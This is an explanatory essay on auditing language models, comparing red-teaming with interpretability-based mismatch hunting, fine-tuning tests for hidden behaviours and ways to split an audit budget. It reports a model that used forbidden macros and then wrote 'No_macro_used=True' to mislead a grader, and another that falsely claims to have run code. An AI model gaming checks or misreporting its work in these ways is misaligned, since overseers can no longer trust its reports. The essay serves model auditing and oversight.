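This is the most serious evidence against mismatch hunting so far, but it partly reflects how CHIVE selects behaviors. The main test kept only behaviors with a concrete cause that the agent could isolate by editing the prompt. A behavior that depended on something absent from the prompt, such as a belief about who would grade the answer, would be less likely to qualify.

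Some natural behaviors do produce mismatches. When Opus 4.6 was about to answer an English prompt in Russian, its NLA described the text as Russian. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its NLA described an attempt to mislead a grader, although the model hadn't mentioned one. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often natural behaviors produce mismatches.

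CHIVE also can't show whether a model's internals reveal behaviors that its outputs don't, because Opus found every behavior in the study by reading outputs. The 30% threshold excluded rare behaviors, which red-teamers are most likely to miss. CHIVE didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This ruled out ablation and steering, so the study tested only half of what someone looking for mismatches would do.

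In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple mistakes or odd choices. A model may have clearer representations of more sophisticated behavior, such as trying to fool a grader. They still find it discouraging that the tools didn't help with simple behaviors, and recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence".

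### Combining the two searches

An auditor can use a mismatch to choose what to red-team. The auditor runs the model on generic prompts and lists the concepts that appear in its features or NLA descriptions but not in the prompts. For each concept, a helper model writes about 20 varied prompts about it, and another model screens the replies. AuditBench's helpers can already take a hint about what to write. In the programming case, this procedure would have turned "competitive programming" into a set of specific tests, which the agent failed to do. Nobody has compared this procedure with giving the helper random subjects, which would be the right control.

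Red-teaming can also help an auditor decide which internals to examine. Once a red-teamer has found a strange behavior, the auditor can compare activations on transcripts where it occurs with activations on similar transcripts where it doesn't. The successful NLA audits worked roughly this way. But editing the prompt should usually come first, because it tests causes directly and a complete CHIVE investigation costs only about $1 to $2. Internals are more useful when no simple edit isolates the suspected cause.

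Sometimes a mismatch suggests a behavior but not what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to test for the behavior without the trigger. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behavior while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should learn it more fully under this restriction. They measure

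share recovered = (behavior after restricted fine-tuning) / (behavior after ordinary fine-tuning)

For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The researchers' ordinary test prompts did not trigger this, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the share recovered was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the automated search had found.

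The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, even though the fine-tuning examples were related to the hidden behaviors but didn't match them exactly. An auditor who suspected the "days of the week" neuron could fine-tune the assistant on replies that postpone requests, then do the same with a similar model as a control. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the auditor still has to think of the behavior to test for.

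Someone who has seen only the transcripts should also try to explain each finding, whichever search produced it. If that person reaches the same conclusion, examining the model's internals has confirmed it but added little. Karvonen and colleagues note that most published case studies lack this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

### Dividing a budget

The basic calculation for each search is

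cost per new problem = (cost of following up one candidate) / (chance that it leads to a new problem)

Suppose suspicious transcripts cost $2 each to investigate and 2% of them reveal a new problem. Red-teaming then costs $100 per new problem. If mismatches that have passed the early checks cost $20 each to investigate and 1% of them lead to a new problem, mismatch hunting costs $2,000 per new problem. These numbers are invented, but red-teaming could realistically be cheaper at first. Its success rate falls as red-teamers use up the easy problems. At 0.1%, the two methods would cost the same per new problem, and below that rate any additional money should go to investigating mismatches.

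Since nobody knows these rates in advance, an auditor can adapt the rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues used for choosing between groups. The auditor divides the budget into blocks of equal cost, gives each block to one of the searches, and counts a payoff of 1 if it turns up a bad behavior that neither search had found before. Suppose 120 blocks of red-teaming have an average payoff of 0.10 and 30 blocks of mismatch hunting have an average of 0.05. The scores are

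red-teaming: 0.10 + √(2 ln 150 / 120) ≈ 0.39

mismatch hunting: 0.05 + √(2 ln 150 / 30) ≈ 0.63

The next block goes to mismatch hunting, because 30 blocks are too few to rule out a higher success rate. If the averages stayed the same, mismatch hunting would still receive about 360 of the first 1,000 blocks, a large share for the less productive search. The rule therefore suits a long-running program better than a single audit.

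For a single audit, fixing the split between red-teaming and mismatches at the start is simpler. Nobody has tested any particular split, but four-fifths for red-teaming and one-fifth for mismatches seems reasonable, because prompting tools did best in AuditBench and activation tools added nothing in CHIVE. The share for mismatches should be larger if the model has had narrow fine-tuning or comes from an untrusted source, because planted behaviors are the most likely to leave out-of-place concepts behind.

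The auditor can adjust the split by checking how much the findings overlap. Suppose red-teamers find 40 behaviors, mismatch hunters find 10, and 4 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, red-teaming has found about 4 in 10 of all the behaviors, so the total is around

40 × 10 / 4 = 100

The two searches together have found 46 behaviors, which leaves about 54 undiscovered. The number remaining is probably higher, because a behavior that is easy to find with one method is often easy to find with the other. If the red-teamers had already found all 10 of the behaviors that mismatch hunting found, the auditor would have little reason to continue mismatch hunting on that model.
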